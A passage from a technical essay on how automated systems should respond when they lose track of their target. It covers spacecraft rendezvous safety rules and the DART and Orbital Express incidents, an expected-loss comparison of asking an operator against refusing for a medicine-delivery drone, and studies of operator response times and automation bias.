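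Longer sessions also give the tumour more time to move. If the prostate drifts at random and is typically 1 mm out after one minute, it will typically be 2 mm out after four minutes and 3 mm after nine, because random drift grows with the square root of time. The chance of being more than 2 mm out in a given direction, forwards or backwards, rises from 32 percent to 50 percent. Tighter limits can therefore feed on themselves, as each pause lengthens the session and makes the next one more likely. In the first KIM trial, with a limit of 3 mm for five seconds, only 14.5 percent of the first 200 fractions needed a pause, compared with 51 percent in SPARK at 2 mm. (The first figure comes from just six patients, who received smaller daily doses.)

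Movement during the pause does no harm if staff take a new image and reposition the patient to correct for it before they restart. Resuming on the old position would be much riskier. In the pancreatic patient Guo and Mao studied, the markers moved by up to 7.3 mm between the end of one held breath and the start of the next. That is more than three times the movement that led staff to stop the beam in SPARK, although this is a single patient and the pancreas moves more with breathing than the prostate does.

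## Spacecraft that lose sight of the vehicle they approach

A spacecraft that turns off its thrusters keeps moving and may still hit the vehicle it was approaching, whereas turning off a radiotherapy beam ends the patient's exposure at once. Other objects are rarely nearby in orbit, so the spacecraft is unlikely to follow the wrong one. It is more likely to be able to determine the target's direction but not its distance, closing speed or relative orientation.

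### Hold points, corridors and the keep-out zone

In an automated approach, people or computers on the ground usually control the launch and the long chase that follows, according to the textbook *Automated Rendezvous and Docking of Spacecraft*. In the final stages, the two spacecraft are close together in nearly the same orbital plane, and the approaching one relies much more on its own sensors.

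The best-known rules for these stages protect the International Space Station. *Where did the Visiting Vehicle Requirements Come From* (Lane, 2015), a set of NASA slides, traces them to the mid-1990s, when Europe and Japan proposed cargo ships for the station. Planners defined an ellipsoid around the station, about 4 km long and 2 km across, with a keep-out sphere of 200 m radius inside it. Partners could design their own routes to the ellipsoid, but closer in, a ship has to stay within corridors that engineers have analysed beforehand.

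The approach includes hold points, where the ship stops relative to the station and waits. Controllers check the ship, its sensors and the station, then decide whether it may continue. A ship that receives no approval stays where it is, so this is confirm mode with a cautious timeout default.

Hold points also let controllers check a new sensor before the ship depends on it. Far from the station, a ship can compare its own satellite-navigation data with the station's. Closer in, the station's structure blocks those signals, and the ship needs lasers or cameras instead.

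*JERG-2-026*, the Japanese space agency JAXA's safety standard for servicing satellites in orbit, defines a keep-out zone as a region around the target that the approaching spacecraft must not enter unintentionally. Designers have to allow for the accuracy of the position and orientation data, so poorer tracking calls for a larger zone. The Aerospace Corporation (2018), an American research organisation, used the International Space Station's rules as a model for close approaches elsewhere.

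### A path that misses without thrust

A ship at a hold point is not parked, because it needs its thrusters to stay there. A spacecraft in a lower orbit travels faster than one above it. If both orbits are circular and differ in height by h, the lower spacecraft gains

Δx = 3πh

on the other in each orbit. Suppose a cargo ship is holding 1 km behind the station when its thrusters fail, and small errors in its position and speed have left it in a circular orbit 10 m lower than the station's. It gains 94 m per orbit and arrives after about 16 hours. It is then 10 m below the station's centre, which probably means a collision with a structure more than 100 m wide. (Air drag would change these figures, since it slows the ship and the station at different rates.)

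A passively safe trajectory misses the target even with no further thrust. *Rendezvous Mission Risk Reduction Through Passive Safety Analysis* (Goggin and Spencer, 2018) notes that designers routinely plan approaches this way for both human and robotic flights. The simplest method is to stay well below the target. NASA's DART spacecraft, whose mission later went wrong, at one stage flew 7.5 km below and 40 km behind its target. A spacecraft 7.5 km lower gains about 71 km per orbit, so if DART's engines had failed there, it would have passed safely underneath in a little over half an orbit.

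Lane lists two such measures for the station. One is a trajectory that stays safe for 24 hours, or about 15 orbits. The other is offset targeting, in which a ship aims its engine burns at a point away from the station so that it flies past if the next burn doesn't happen.

Eventually, though, a spacecraft that is going to dock has to head for the station. Suppose its thrusters fail when it is 100 m behind the station and closing at 0.5 m/s. Its forward speed carries it into a slightly higher orbit, so it drifts upwards as it advances. After three and a half minutes it draws level with the docking port, about 24 m too high. It would miss a small satellite at that distance, but it might well hit part of the station.

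### What two failures must not cause

Safety close to the station depends on equipment that can fail. In June 2024, thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it approached the station with two astronauts on board. FOX 35 Orlando's *Boeing Starliner* (2026) reports that the capsule regained control before docking. NASA put the flight in its most serious mishap category only in February 2026, after a review that criticised managers for accepting technical problems they did not fully understand, according to Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026).

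NASA's *ISS Safety Requirements Document* (2019) sets the basic rule on failures, which depends on how much harm a hazard could do. Separate documents add requirements for particular vehicles.

| Hazard | Examples | What must not be able to cause it | Controls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Injury that does not disable, loss of an uncrewed cargo ship | One failure or one operator error | Two |
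| Catastrophic | Death or disabling injury, loss of the station or of a vehicle that carries crew | Any two failures, two operator errors, or one of each | Three |

A collision that wrecks the station is classed as catastrophic, so a visiting ship normally needs three controls against it. The ship must still avoid causing the catastrophe after two failures, but it need not be able to continue its mission at that point. For some hazards, NASA also accepts proven design standards in place of a required number of controls.

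Engineers often call a system "fail-operational, fail-safe" if it keeps working after one failure and becomes safe after a second. NASA's rule is less demanding because it does not require the docking to continue after the first failure. A spacecraft that backs away at once can comply, provided one more failure still won't cause a collision. The docking may therefore be fail-safe from the start, but the ability to brake or retreat must be fail-operational for at least one failure.

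Under the rule, a controller's mistaken command counts as one of the two faults, just as a broken valve does. NASA, like the Pentagon in MIL-STD-882E, ranks procedures and crew training last among hazard controls, partly because it is hard to verify that crew members understand a safety measure and can carry it out in time. Three controls do not give threefold protection if they all use the same wrong information.

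### How DART hit its target

NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* describes such a case. The agency launched DART on 15 April 2005 to find an old communications satellite, MUBLCOM, and manoeuvre around it without human help. The $110 million mission was supposed to last 24 hours, but DART hit the satellite less than 11 hours in.

DART's software estimated the spacecraft's position and speed and compared them with measurements. When the two differed too much, it discarded the estimate and restarted from the main satellite-navigation receiver. But that receiver's velocity measurement was wrong by about 0.6 m/s, and the software gave its own estimates too much weight for later measurements to correct the error. The estimate kept drifting, and the software restarted it about every three minutes. DART used far too much fuel because it kept firing its thrusters to correct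 apparent errors in its path that were partly errors in the estimate.

The team could have found this problem before launch. It had never installed a fix for the velocity fault, and its simulations assumed that the receiver measured velocity perfectly. Engineers had also changed the weighting late in development and did not test the change properly because they were under pressure to launch on time.

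Near the target, DART was supposed to switch to a laser sensor. Between 500 and 200 m away, the sensor would supply only the direction to MUBLCOM, and closer in it would also supply distance and orientation. To start using the full data, DART had to pass through an imaginary sphere of 6.3 m radius, 200 m behind the satellite. It missed the sphere by less than 2 m, so it never started using the full data and continued with an accurate direction but a badly wrong distance. The accurate direction made matters worse by keeping DART pointed straight at MUBLCOM.

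At a hold point, a spacecraft waits until it has approval to continue. The sphere served a similar purpose but had the wrong default, so DART continued without the distance data it needed. Holding might not have saved DART either, because its estimate of its own position was wrong. It could have retreated, since backing away requires only the target's direction, and DART had a good measurement of that.

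DART's collision-avoidance system activated 1 minute and 23 seconds before impact. If the spacecraft was already closing at its final speed of 1.5 m/s, it was then about 125 m away. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of

1.5² / (2 × 125) = 0.009 m/s²,

about a thousandth of the acceleration of gravity on Earth. Unlike the Uber car in Tempe, DART probably had plenty of time. But the avoidance system used the same navigation data as the steering. At the moment of impact, the software's estimate was that MUBLCOM was 130 m away and that DART was retreating at 0.3 m/s.

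DART began its departure 3 minutes and 49 seconds later, and only because its software had calculated that the fuel was nearly gone, although about 30 percent was left. MUBLCOM survived but ended up in a slightly higher orbit.

Ground staff had noticed the navigation trouble and the fuel use before the collision, but DART could not receive commands. Its designers had considered this consistent with a demonstration of autonomy, although a spacecraft able to accept a single abort command would still have been autonomous in every other respect.

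The investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind have a collision-avoidance sensor completely independent of their main navigation sensors. They also criticised the team's failure analysis, which had considered navigation parts that stopped working but not parts that worked badly. The station's rule, which is based on counting failures, would cover a problem like DART's only if engineers counted a 0.6 m/s error in a receiver's velocity reading as a failure.

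### How Orbital Express retreated and lost its partner

Two years later, another American mission had a serious fault much closer to its target but avoided a collision. The military research agency DARPA launched Orbital Express in March 2007 to test refuelling and repair in orbit. The mission had two satellites, a servicing craft called ASTRO and a client called NextSat, which were to separate and dock several times (DARPA, *Orbital Express*, 2007).

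On 11 May, ASTRO was holding 10 m from NextSat when the computer that processed its sensor data developed a serious fault. ASTRO's fault protection immediately put the spacecraft on an abort trajectory to a hold point 120 m away, according to a DARPA statement published by SpaceRef (2007). The spacecraft then lost relative navigation, so it could no longer measure where NextSat was. The satellites had moved further apart than planned, and ASTRO drifted up to several kilometres away.

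The retreat prevented a collision but made NextSat harder to find again. It was still worthwhile, because at several kilometres the team had days to plan a recovery, whereas at 10 m a drift of 5 cm/s could have closed the gap in about three minutes. ASTRO also switched on its second sensor computer. Spaceflight Now reported that radiation can cause this type of failure, but engineers had not yet found the cause.

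The satellites docked again. On the next flight after the recovery, ASTRO backed away to 120 m, flew around NextSat and captured it without help from the ground, SpaceRef reported. The team also used this flight to check many of the problems from May.

At the end of the mission, DARPA deliberately had ASTRO lose track of NextSat. SpaceNews reports that ASTRO flew beyond the range of its sensors, returned using position data from the US Space Surveillance Network, which tracks objects in orbit, and then switched back to its own sensors. Outside tracking data is useful after a retreat because it does not depend on whatever the spacecraft has lost.

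### Two aborts near a dead rocket stage

Unlike NextSat, debris is not built to be approached. In 2024 the Japanese company Astroscale sent its satellite ADRAS-J to inspect an old rocket's upper stage for the Japanese space agency. From several hundred kilometres away, ADRAS-J first measured only the direction to the stage. DART had been dangerous with good direction data alone, but at that range ADRAS-J had ample time to work out the distance from how the direction changed as it moved. Closer in, it used a lidar.

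In June, ADRAS-J was circling the stage at a distance of about 50 m. A third of the way round, its collision-avoidance system triggered an abort because of an unexpected problem with the satellite's orientation, and it moved away (Astroscale, 2024). The company said that the manoeuvre worked as designed and that it had identified the cause, which its announcement did not specify. This is the company's own assessment, but JAXA's *CRD2 Phase I / ADRAS-J Update* (2024) confirms that the satellite photographed the stage during a fly-around on 15 July.

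The spacecraft later came within 15 m of the stage, directly below the point where a future mission is meant to grip it. It held position there until a problem with its orientation relative to the stage triggered another abort. Via Satellite (2024) reports that the spacecraft did not reach the final distance Astroscale had intended.

An abort uses some fuel and delays an inspection mission by a few weeks, but the stage will still be there for the next attempt. A satellite that has to grip the stage will eventually have to continue its approach at distances where ADRAS-J turned back. The aborts are therefore evidence for the design of the retreat, but they do not show how safely a satellite could make contact.

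### When people on the ground can decide

For flights to the station, people can approve each major step. Lane describes how a visiting ship's control centre commands the ship while Houston commands the station, and the two exchange data and talk throughout. Someone must have final authority near the station, so the rules specify when that authority transfers. The astronauts also watch the approach. A signal and its reply take only about half a second to travel through a relay satellite in high orbit, so people usually take longer to decide than the signals take to travel.

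If people learn of a problem early, they can steer the spacecraft themselves rather than only approve a step. On 22 March 2026 an antenna needed for automatic docking failed to deploy on the Russian cargo ship Progress MS-33. Live Science's *Russian rocket en route to ISS suffers major antenna glitch* reports that NASA announced the fault about 40 minutes after launch, two days before the planned docking, and said a cosmonaut on the station would steer the ship if nobody could fix the antenna. The crew guided the ship in by remote control, according to Zak's *Progress MS-33 to re-supply the ISS*.

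Without continuous contact with the ground, the spacecraft has to make more decisions on its own. In low orbit, a single ground station can communicate with it for only about ten minutes at a time. Spaceflight Now reported that on their first free flight, the Orbital Express satellites separated, held 10 m apart for about an hour and docked again, mostly out of contact. Controllers could approve that flight beforehand but could not have stopped it while the satellites were out of contact.

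Distance from Earth has a similar effect. A signal to Mars and back takes about 6 to 44 minutes, so a spacecraft closing on another at 0.1 m/s near Mars would cover at least 36 m before an answer arrived. Controllers could still approve its departure from a hold point, but once it was moving again at close range, the spacecraft would have to respond to a lost sensor on its own.

### Continue, hold or retreat

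The most readily available safe response changes as the spacecraft approaches its target. The distances below are for a large target such as the space station, and could be shorter for a small satellite.

| Where the spacecraft is | Safest response if it loses relative navigation | What the response needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of kilometres away, in a lower orbit | Continue on the passively safe path and skip the next burn towards the target | No thrust, if the path really is safe |
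| At a hold point a few hundred metres to a few kilometres away | Hold while another sensor gives a reliable position, otherwise retreat | Thrusters and a position estimate |
| Inside the keep-out zone | Retreat along a path checked in advance | Thrusters and a reliable direction |
| In the last metre before docking | Often continue to contact | Correct alignment and low speed |

Holding position is the most demanding of these responses for a spacecraft that has lost its target, because the spacecraft has to know where it is to stay there. It may be able to hold briefly by prediction, but the prediction error grows as it did for the drone's coasting track.

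The last row applies because a spacecraft needs distance to stop. One closing at 0.1 m/s that can slow down at 0.01 m/s² needs half a metre and ten seconds. If it loses its sensor with 30 cm to go, it cannot avoid touching the station. A docking mechanism can absorb a gentle contact at the planned speed and angle, but a late burst of thrust could turn the spacecraft and make the contact worse.

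## Operator confirmation compared with refusal when time is short

Controllers who hold a spacecraft at a safe distance can take hours to approve its next move. A system that loses its target mid-action usually has seconds, so its designer has to decide whether a person's answer is worth waiting for. A short calculation of expected losses shows what that decision depends on, and experiments with pilots, drivers and drone operators give rough values for some of its terms.

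### When asking costs less than refusing

Suppose a drone is carrying prescription medicine to a hiker whom its operator has selected from a group. The group passes behind some rocks, and when people reappear, the drone may no longer be following the same hiker. Let p be the probability that it is. If the drone hands the medicine to the wrong hiker, who may take it and fall ill, the loss is W. If it turns back while following the right one, that hiker has to wait for another flight, and the loss is M.

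Continuing does harm only if the track is on the wrong person, so its expected loss is (1 − p)W. The expected loss from refusing is pM. (If the track is wrong, the right hiker goes without medicine whether or not the drone continues, so that loss cancels out.) Continuing is therefore better than refusing only if

p > W / (W + M).

If a wrong delivery is ten times as bad as a missed one, with W = 100 and M = 10, the threshold is 100/110, or about 0.91. A track with p = 0.9 falls just short, and the two options are nearly equal, with an expected loss of 10 from continuing and 9 from refusing.

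Confirm mode adds the chance q that the operator answers in time, the chance a that the operator rejects a right track, and the chance b that the operator approves a wrong one. If the drone turns back when no answer comes, the expected loss is

q[paM + (1 − p)bW] + (1 − q)pM.

Suppose the operator answers in time in 60 percent of cases and errs 5 percent of the time in either direction. The loss is 0.6 × (0.45 + 0.5) + 0.4 × 9 = 4.17, less than half the loss from refusing. If the operator instead approves everything, the loss is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6, which is worse for the hikers than refusing at once, even though the operator's answers are right nine times out of ten.

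The next table repeats the calculation for a track that is almost certainly right and for one that is a coin toss.

| Rule | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue without asking | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Refuse at once | 9.9 | 9 | 5 |
| Ask, and refuse if no answer comes | 4.29 | 4.17 | 3.65 |
| Ask, and continue if no answer comes | 0.73 | 4.57 | 21.65 |
| Ask an operator who approves everything, and refuse if no answer comes | 4.56 | 9.6 | 32 |

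The loss from asking a careful operator, and refusing if no answer comes in time, is about the same in every column, so this is a sensible choice when nobody knows p very well. When the track is 99 percent certain, however, turning back whenever the operator is slow loses many good deliveries, and continuing without an answer gives a much lower loss. At 50 percent, continuing without an answer is disastrous. The best default on timeout is therefore whatever the system should do if it had no operator.

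When silence means refusal and the wait does no harm, q has no influence on whether asking beats refusing. A low q only makes the benefit smaller. What decides the matter is the quality of the answers, and asking is better if

b / (1 − a) < pM / [(1 − p)W].

At p = 0.9, an operator who rejects 5 percent of right tracks could approve up to 85 percent of wrong ones and still be worth asking. At p = 0.5, the limit is 9.5 percent. The operator therefore has to be more accurate when the track is more doubtful, which is also when it is hardest to judge.

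p is the least trustworthy number in this calculation because it comes from the software whose track is in question. If the software reports 0.95 and the true figure is 0.8, the threshold rule lets the drone continue at an expected loss of 20, when refusing would have meant a loss of 8. After an unnoticed identity switch, the reported figure may be close to 1, in which case the drone will neither request confirmation nor refuse.

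### The last moment to abort

If harm follows T seconds after the problem begins and the system needs s seconds to break off, it can abort until T − s. The medicine drone might be 12 seconds from handing over its parcel when the group reappears, and need 3 seconds to stop. It must then begin to abort within 9 seconds. The software takes one second to detect the uncertainty, which leaves the operator 8 seconds, less any delay on the radio link.

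A designer who thinks 8 seconds is too short might allow 10. For the last two seconds of the countdown, answering "no" could no longer stop the delivery, so the request would amount to continuation even if the manual describes the timeout default as refusal. The loss would then be the one in the table's fourth row instead of its third. At p = 0.9 it rises only from 4.17 to 4.57, but at p = 0.5 it rises from 3.65 to 21.65, more than four times the loss from refusing at once. In Tempe, Uber's action suppression likewise lasted until braking could no longer prevent the crash.

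The log also records a late answer, such as a "no" tapped at 9.5 seconds, as having arrived before the timeout, so a designer who measures q from the log will overestimate it.

Some systems can postpone the last abort moment. If the drone can hover safely while it waits, the operator may have minutes instead of seconds to answer, so q approaches 1 and the expected loss falls towards 0.95. There is then little reason to refuse outright, because asking while hovering protects the hikers just as well and keeps the delivery possible. Choosing between asking and refusing is hard mainly for systems that cannot pause, such as a spacecraft on its final approach or a missile.

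Waiting may also do harm, for example by draining the battery or by keeping a radiotherapy beam on while its position is in doubt. In the example at p = 0.9, asking reduces the loss by 9 − 4.17 = 4.83 compared with refusing, so it remains worthwhile only while the harm from waiting is less than 4.83.

### How long people take to answer

Most of the evidence on response times comes from car simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 average take-over times. Take-over time was measured from when the car alerted the driver or a hazard appeared until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

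Much of that range reflects how much time drivers had. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and took almost 20 seconds, presumably because there was no reason to hurry. An earlier review, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, found mean responses of 1.14 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds, 2.05 seconds when they had 4, and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. Drivers used about a third to a half of the available time. Designers therefore cannot use a response time measured under one deadline to set a different deadline.

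Other conditions changed the answer by a second or more:

| Comparison within the same study | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 s slower |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual alert | 1.41 s faster |
| Second take-over instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |

The results for closed eyes and for the type of alert come from five or fewer studies each. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates alerts with take-over times 64.7 percent shorter. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller benefit of 0.58 seconds from having an alert at all. Whichever figure is closer, both results suggest that a confirm mode that only draws a box on the screen wastes part of the operator's 8 seconds.

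Two older reviews cited by Zhang and colleagues broadly suggest that the minimum of ten seconds before an automated car starts to stop is enough for a driver. One called less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other called 10 seconds adequate. The minimum is also well above the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but averages are a poor guide to safety because crashes come from the slowest drivers. The pooled data also leave out people who did not respond at all. If 95 drivers out of 100 take over in 2.7 seconds and five never do, the published average is still 2.7 seconds, but q cannot exceed 0.95. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe.

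They also measured when drivers acted, but not how well. Some of the studies they cite found that drivers steered or braked quickly but dangerously when time was short. A driver who looks up sees the road directly and may need only to brake, while an operator who has to tell two hikers apart must find both on a screen, remember what the designated one looked like and choose. Driver take-over times are therefore probably closer to a minimum for the operator's task than to a typical figure.

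### Consent and veto

Engineers distinguish management by consent, in which the system acts only if a person approves, from management by exception, in which it acts unless a person vetoes it. On a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, consent is level 5 and a veto with limited time is level 6. Although these levels are adjacent, they produce opposite results when the operator doesn't answer. In the table of expected losses, consent corresponds to the row in which the drone refuses if it gets no answer, and a veto corresponds to the row in which it continues.

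Experiments have not established that either operator confirmation (consent) or refusal (veto) is better. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people supervise up to four simulated drones. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that consent produced the best performance and the best understanding of the situation in that study, but that a follow-up by Ruff and others in 2004 found no difference between consent and veto.

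Cummings and Mitchell ran their own test with 12 participants, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences in two half-hour sessions. Three participants used each of four interfaces. With three of the interfaces, nothing fired until the participant ordered it. With the fourth, the computer armed and fired automatically after displaying a veto box for up to 30 seconds. From time to time a chat message removed a target from the list, so a participant who missed or forgot the message could destroy something that was no longer a target.

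Participants destroyed seven wrong targets in the busy sessions, which each had nominally three chances for this error, and one in the quiet sessions, which each had two. The rates were therefore about 7 in 36 and 1 in 24, a statistically significant difference. The difference between interfaces was not significant. People with the veto hit more wrong targets than those with two of the other interfaces, and Cummings and Mitchell suspect complacency, since the veto group also had the best grasp of what was currently happening. But the group with the least automation also did badly, which trust in a computer can hardly explain. Three people per interface are too few to separate the explanations. Cummings and Mitchell advise against relying on a veto where a wrong action would have severe consequences. A better reason for this advice than their data is that a system with a veto acts whenever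 the operator fails to respond in time.

Operators also need enough time for a veto to be more than a formality. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* reports that Patriot crews had ten seconds to veto a computer solution, much less than the minute or so that the British inquiry gave for the Tornado.

Requiring consent also has a weakness, because operators can approve an action without noticing a problem with it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents. In each descent, the pilots received instructions from air traffic control that the aircraft's automation could carry out once they consented, and each descent contained a different hidden conflict. Pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially when time was short. The study did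 not include a veto, so it can't show that consent is worse than a veto.

*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), a conference paper on the same line of research, separates conflicts over the goal, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft, from conflicts over how the automation carries a goal out. Pilots did particularly badly with conflicts over implementation, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. An identity switch resembles an implementation conflict because the operator agrees with the goal of reaching the hiker, but the drone is following the wrong person. A prompt that reads "Continue to hiker?" directs the operator's attention to the goal rather than to whether the drone is following the right person.

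### Why people approve wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. Cummings tested a simple decision aid for people who supervise the US Navy's Tomahawk missiles and found that it could lead to this bias. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) gave 18 people a simulated targeting task with an imperfect aid. When the aid was usually right, its occasional mistakes reduced accuracy more if it recommended a decision than if it only presented the relevant information.

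Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, reports that pilots who trusted air traffic control highly missed more conflicts, but so did pilots with little trust in the automation. Olson attributes this to pilots being unable to predict what the automation would do next and getting poor feedback about its goals. If that is right, showing operators what the system is about to do would achieve more than telling them to be more sceptical.

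*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a more recent study of human oversight of AI, examined how time pressure affected people making pathology assessments with and without AI help. The AI improved their performance overall. Time pressure did not significantly change how often a wrong suggestion misled them, but it made them rely more on the AI, and their errors became more severe. When people estimate a number, leaning further towards a wrong suggestion makes the answer somewhat worse. An operator choosing between two hikers can't be partly wrong, so the same tendency would probably lead to more wrong approvals.

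*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used signal detection theory, which measures how well a person can tell two cases apart separately from how much evidence the person requires before saying yes. Across 20 decisions, participants who received recommendations changed their thresholds, while those who received none kept a cautious, steady threshold. Ordinary measures of performance can miss this change.

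In the medicine drone example, suppose the evidence for right and wrong tracks follows two bell curves of equal width whose centres are two standard deviations apart. An operator whose threshold is midway between them rejects 16 percent of right tracks and approves 16 percent of wrong ones. With p = 0.9, 84 percent of the answers are correct and the expected loss per answer is 3.0. If the operator becomes readier to approve tracks, shifting the threshold by one standard deviation, but is no better at telling right from wrong ones, they reject only 2 percent of right tracks but approve half of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 93 percent, but the expected loss rises to 5.2, so a manager who rated operators on accuracy would reward the change.

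This is why a company that relies on confirm mode needs to know b, the share of wrong tracks that its operators approve. It can measure b by staging identity switches in training or in recorded flights. Counting operators' correct answers in ordinary use reveals very little about b, because the correct answer is usually the same.

### What the operator may know

Asking the operator can help because the operator may have information the software lacks. The operator may remember that the designated hiker has a limp, see the group through a second camera, or have just heard over the phone that the hiker has turned back. No improvement to the drone's tracker would supply that last fact. An operator who recognises a wrong track can also designate the right hiker again, provided that hiker is still in view. In the example at p = 0.9, this would reduce the expected loss by at most another 0.57.

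The experiment by Cummings and Mitchell tested this advantage, although that was not its main purpose. The automated firing followed preset conditions, while participants could read in the chat which targets were off the list. Participants still destroyed eight of those targets in total. An operator's extra knowledge helps only if the operator can recall it in the seconds available.

The operator often has no more information than the software. If the camera shows two figures in grey rain jackets at 200 m, the operator sees the same image, usually after the radio link has compressed it. Without other evidence, the operator can at best choose the option that was already best without asking, and may do worse by guessing. If the operator misjudges 5 percent of right tracks and 50 percent of wrong ones, the expected loss from asking is 6.87 at p = 0.9, compared with 9 for refusing. At p = 0.5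 it is 17.15, more than three times the loss from refusing. When p is near 0.5, a system should therefore ask only if there is some reason to think the operator has evidence that the software lacks.

Operators also have other tasks. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* estimated how many drones one person can control, with and without counting the time drones spend waiting for attention. Including those waits reduced the estimate by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators lost situational awareness and took time to notice that a drone needed attention. Even with a veto arrangement, which requires less of the operator, the estimate fell by 36 percent.

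An operator who takes 5 seconds over each question can answer one drone within the 8-second window. If two drones send questions at the same moment, the second answer arrives after 10 seconds, which is too late, so q falls from 1 to 0.5. Simultaneous questions are likely, because fog or a crowded path will make several tracks doubtful at once. In the Cummings and Mitchell test, one overloaded participant left a drone circling a target for nearly five minutes before noticing that it had stopped following its plan. That participant missed six targets, while another who concentrated on two drones at a time missed three. Deliberately neglecting some drones was the better strategy, but it works only if the neglected drones do something safe on their own.

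### Earlier alerts, alternatives and advance instructions

The drone could give its operator more time by sending the alert when the group approaches the rocks instead of when it comes out, which might add ten seconds. One of the reviews summarised by Zhang and colleagues found that drivers with longer time budgets took over later but did so better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that engineers should give drivers more time, for instance with longer-range sensors, rather than try to make them respond ever faster.

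Earlier warnings are less certain, however, and people under pressure may not allow for that. One of the interfaces in the Cummings and Mitchell test highlighted periods when the participant would probably be overloaded. Its forecasts were highly reliable for the next five minutes but much less so for 10 to 15 minutes ahead. In busy sessions, participants treated all the forecasts as equally likely, spent their time asking for schedule changes, and scored worse than people with simpler displays. A drone that asks for confirmation at every clump of rocks would also be right about the hiker nearly every time, so the operator would get into the habit of tapping "yes". Alerting the operator early and asking only if doubt remains would avoid some of this, since an alert needs no answer.

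Alternatively, the drone could ask the operator which hiker is the target, instead of drawing a box around the likelier one and asking for approval. It would show both people at the same size, next to the picture the operator tapped at the start. The operator couldn't answer that question with a habitual "yes". *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* supports designs that help people keep their own standard of evidence, and the results of Rovira and her colleagues also favour showing information over recommending a choice. However, comparing three pictures takes longer than approving one. The screen also needs a "neither" button so that an operator who sees two strangers doesn't have to pick one.

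In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and people at the United States Military Academy had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft with partly or fully hidden features was friendly or hostile. They gave their own answer before receiving advice from what the researchers described as an AI or a human analyst. Designers could borrow this procedure to see when advice changes a person's mind. In a real system with 8 seconds, though, there may be time for only the first answer. The software could then compare that answer with its own choice and refuse to act if they differ.

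Operators can also decide before the flight. They might instruct the system to turn back if two people match the designated hiker, or to continue only if the hiker was out of sight for less than three seconds. This requires no radio link or hurried decision, and the operator can consider how harmful the particular medicine would be to a stranger. The operator is effectively choosing the timeout default and the threshold for p. But operators have to imagine the situation in advance. Olson and Sarter traced many of their pilots' mistakes to difficulty in predicting what the automation would do. An operator who misjudges how often walkers overlap on a busy path could write a rule that sends every flight home.

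Combining an advance instruction with an operator override is better than relying on either alone. The drone follows the instruction unless an operator with fresh information overrides it before the last moment it can abort. If the instruction is to turn back, an operator's failure to respond does no harm, so the drone's designers don't have to assume that somebody is watching.

### What the laboratory leaves out

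Experiments have to produce failures often enough to study them. Cummings and Mitchell gave each participant two or three chances to hit a wrong target in half an hour, and *What is Human in Judgment?* presents ten doubtful aircraft in a row. An operator at work may go for months without a real identity switch. The take-over studies suggest how much the frequency of failures matters. Drivers were a second faster after just one earlier take-over, and being able to anticipate the alert saved about half a second. Most of those studies tested the same people repeatedly, so their results probably apply better to people who expect trouble than to people who have stopped expecting it.

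Most of the people tested were also in no danger. Nearly all the drivers studied by Zhang and colleagues sat in simulators, with only five studies in real cars, and a person who cannot be hurt may see no reason to rush. In a real emergency the same person might react faster, or might freeze or grab the wheel too hard. The $50 prize for the best drone operator in the Cummings and Mitchell test gave participants a reason to try, but far less pressure than knowing that someone may die. Their simulation also ran about four times faster than a real mission, which left out the long dull stretches in which attention drifts.

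Laboratory studies can also exaggerate human weakness. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, though these counts are approximate because its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. Five of the studies that found bias recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their own jobs. A trained operator who knows the hikers may therefore approve fewer wrong tracks than an online volunteer would.

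However, pilots are experts at a familiar task, and the 30 in Olson and Sarter's simulator still often missed conflicts. Expertise also can't supply details that the camera did not record. The worked example assumes an error rate of 5 percent, and a manufacturer can't take a better figure from any of these studies. To get one, it would have to test its own operators with its own pictures and deadlines, include wrong tracks they do not expect, and count everyone who never answers.
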